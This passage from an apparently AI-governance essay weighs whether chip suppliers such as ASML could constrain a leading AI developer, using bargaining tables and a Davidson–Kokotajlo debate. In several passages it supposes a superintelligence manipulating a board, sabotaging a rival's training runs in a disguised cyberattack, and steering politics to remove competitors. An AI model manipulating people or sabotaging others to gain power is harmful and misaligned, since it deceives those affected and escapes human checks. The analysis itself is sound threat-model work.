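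Buying ASML would be expensive but conceivable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*, put its value at about $700 billion in July, and a buyer would normally have to pay more than the market price. A developer that investors expected to dominate the world economy could perhaps pay with its own shares. Companies in the chip industry already buy stakes in one another. For example, the American toolmaker Applied Materials is increasing its stake in the Dutch firm Besi (Euronews, *Dutch chip firm Besi jumps as Applied Materials moves to double stake*, 2026).

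The Dutch government is a harder obstacle. It could block the sale of ASML or restrict exports afterwards, since the factories and most of the engineers would still be under Dutch law. It already cares a good deal about who decides where ASML's machines go. *Mutarea SUA care ar lovi cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa îngrijorează* (Jucan, 2026) reports that on December 2 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called an American bill that could restrict the company's sales to China extremely unwise. A takeover would end ASML's power to bargain over price, but the state would keep most of its power over conduct.

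Davidson didn't think hacking ASML would work, because ASML already expects attempts and keeps important knowledge on machines with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would take OpenBrain many months. ASML's factories contain years' worth of those suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient newcomer would have to wait for parts.

I find Davidson more convincing on this point. Paying suppliers more wouldn't let them produce several years' worth of precision optics in a few months. China's long effort to replace ASML suggests that knowing roughly how the machine works isn't enough, though this is only partial evidence, since China has neither a superintelligence nor free access to Western suppliers. But OpenBrain could work on all its missing inputs at once, so its total delay would be only as long as the slowest one took. If that took a year,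 its chip supply would stall for a year while its existing chips kept running.

Persuasion is much harder to judge, because nobody knows how well a superintelligence could manipulate a board of directors. Davidson accepted that OpenBrain might capture nearly all the gains if its AI were good enough at strategy and persuasion. OpenBrain might not even need manipulation, since a board offered a fortune now might well prefer it to an uncertain deal in six months.

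### Where the two sides part

By the end of the exchange Davidson and Kokotajlo agreed on more than they had at the start. Davidson accepted that there was more than a 5 percent chance of Kokotajlo's fastest scenario, in which superintelligences use thousands of hired or purchased laboratories to build nanotechnology in under three months. What remained came down to four questions:

| Question | Answer that favours suppliers | Answer that favours the leader |
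|---|---|---|
| How large is the software intelligence explosion? | AI gets better but still needs other firms' knowledge | AI can rediscover that knowledge with few experiments |
| How quickly does industry grow when it ends? | Doublings take a year or so | Doublings take a month or less |
| How long does the leader alone have advanced AI? | About six months | Years, perhaps because it sabotages its rivals |
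| Who captures the gains from trade? | Firms with scarce skills and machines | The leader, through persuasion, pressure or monopoly |

The first two questions affect the others. Davidson estimated that, on the timeline in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. That lead would make it easier to copy ASML and to sabotage a rival. If the intelligence explosion were smaller, the same six months might give the leader little more than a better product.

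Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether the suppliers' profits would matter. Davidson pointed out that a rich ASML could spend its money on AI and advanced machines of its own. Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain would keep its best technology and sell only its second best, so ASML could become extremely rich and still be unable to buy anything that let it compete.

Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. It helps the suppliers' case that he treated an embargo as one of the few things that might stop such a country. But he wasn't sure it would work, because that depends on how much industry and raw material a country needs to start a robot economy.

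### Why suppliers need a laggard

ASML's threat to wait is only as good as the company it would be waiting for. The bargaining arithmetic used earlier for a developer and a parts supplier makes this clearer. Suppose a deal between ASML and the leader is worth 100. With no laggard in sight, ASML's fallback is its ordinary business, worth 10, and the leader's is to build its own machines slowly while nobody threatens its position, worth 40. A laggard six months behind changes both numbers. ASML could now sell to the laggard, and the leader would risk losing its lead by refusing:

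| | No laggard | Laggard six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's fallback | 10 | 50 |
| Leader's fallback | 40 | 10 |
| Gain from a deal | 50 | 40 |
| ASML receives | 35 | 70 |
| Leader receives | 65 | 30 |

The laggard doubles ASML's income without buying a single machine.

A laggard's effect on the leader's conduct depends on whether ASML can operate at a loss. If ASML gave up its profit to make the leader behave more cautiously, it could impose a cost of up to 50 with no laggard, but only 40 with one, because beyond that it would be turning down a better offer elsewhere. A government willing to let ASML lose money could impose a cost of up to 60 without a laggard and up to 90 with one, because the leader would then have much more to lose by walking away. So competition between developers mostly raises a commercial supplier's profits, and only a state can use it to gain more control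 over what the leader does.

A six-month pause does little harm to a leader with no close rival, but it may erase the lead of one whose rival is six months behind. The closer the rival, the harder the leader will resist any demand to slow down. A state would get further by imposing the same conditions on both developers, which would also avoid handing the lead to a less careful one.

For now ASML, like Nvidia and TSMC, could easily replace a buyer it refused. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion and more demand than the company can meet. Its partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, also gives it some stake in competition among developers. *ASML-Aktie* (Fóri, 2026) reports that a new round of funding valued Mistral at more than €21 billion and that ASML benefits. Mistral is probably too far behind to substitute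 for the leader, but a supplier with money in several developers has less reason to want one of them to win outright.

Waiting becomes a worse option as industry grows faster. If physical capital doubles every year, a leader that goes ahead without ASML is 1.4 times as large after six months. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as large, and the laggard may have nothing comparable to offer.

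### What would remove the laggard?

The leader could widen the gap simply by improving faster. It could also buy up the chips that its rival needs.

Sabotage would be quicker. Kokotajlo argued that a superintelligence that expected a rival to catch up in six months would have a strong reason to slow the rival down, and would probably find a way. Davidson called this perhaps the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side, because if the leader kept everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, ASML would have no other developer to wait for. A cyberattack on the rival's training runs might slow it enough, and the rival might blame its own engineers for the failures.

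The leader could achieve the same thing legally through politics. Kokotajlo imagined it persuading Washington to merge the American developers' computing into one project to beat China. The merged project would run the leader's AI on most of the chips because it was the most capable. Each American supplier and cloud company would then have one domestic customer for its most valuable product instead of several.

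Export controls are a milder case, and they already exist. If the leader is American and the nearest rival is Chinese, ASML can't credibly threaten to work with the rival, because the Dutch and American governments forbid it to sell its best machines to China. The controls may still be worth having, since a Chinese developer that caught up could be dangerous too. But each restriction that holds back the rival also weakens ASML's bargaining position with the leader, which would depend on a second strong developer in a country ASML is allowed to supply.
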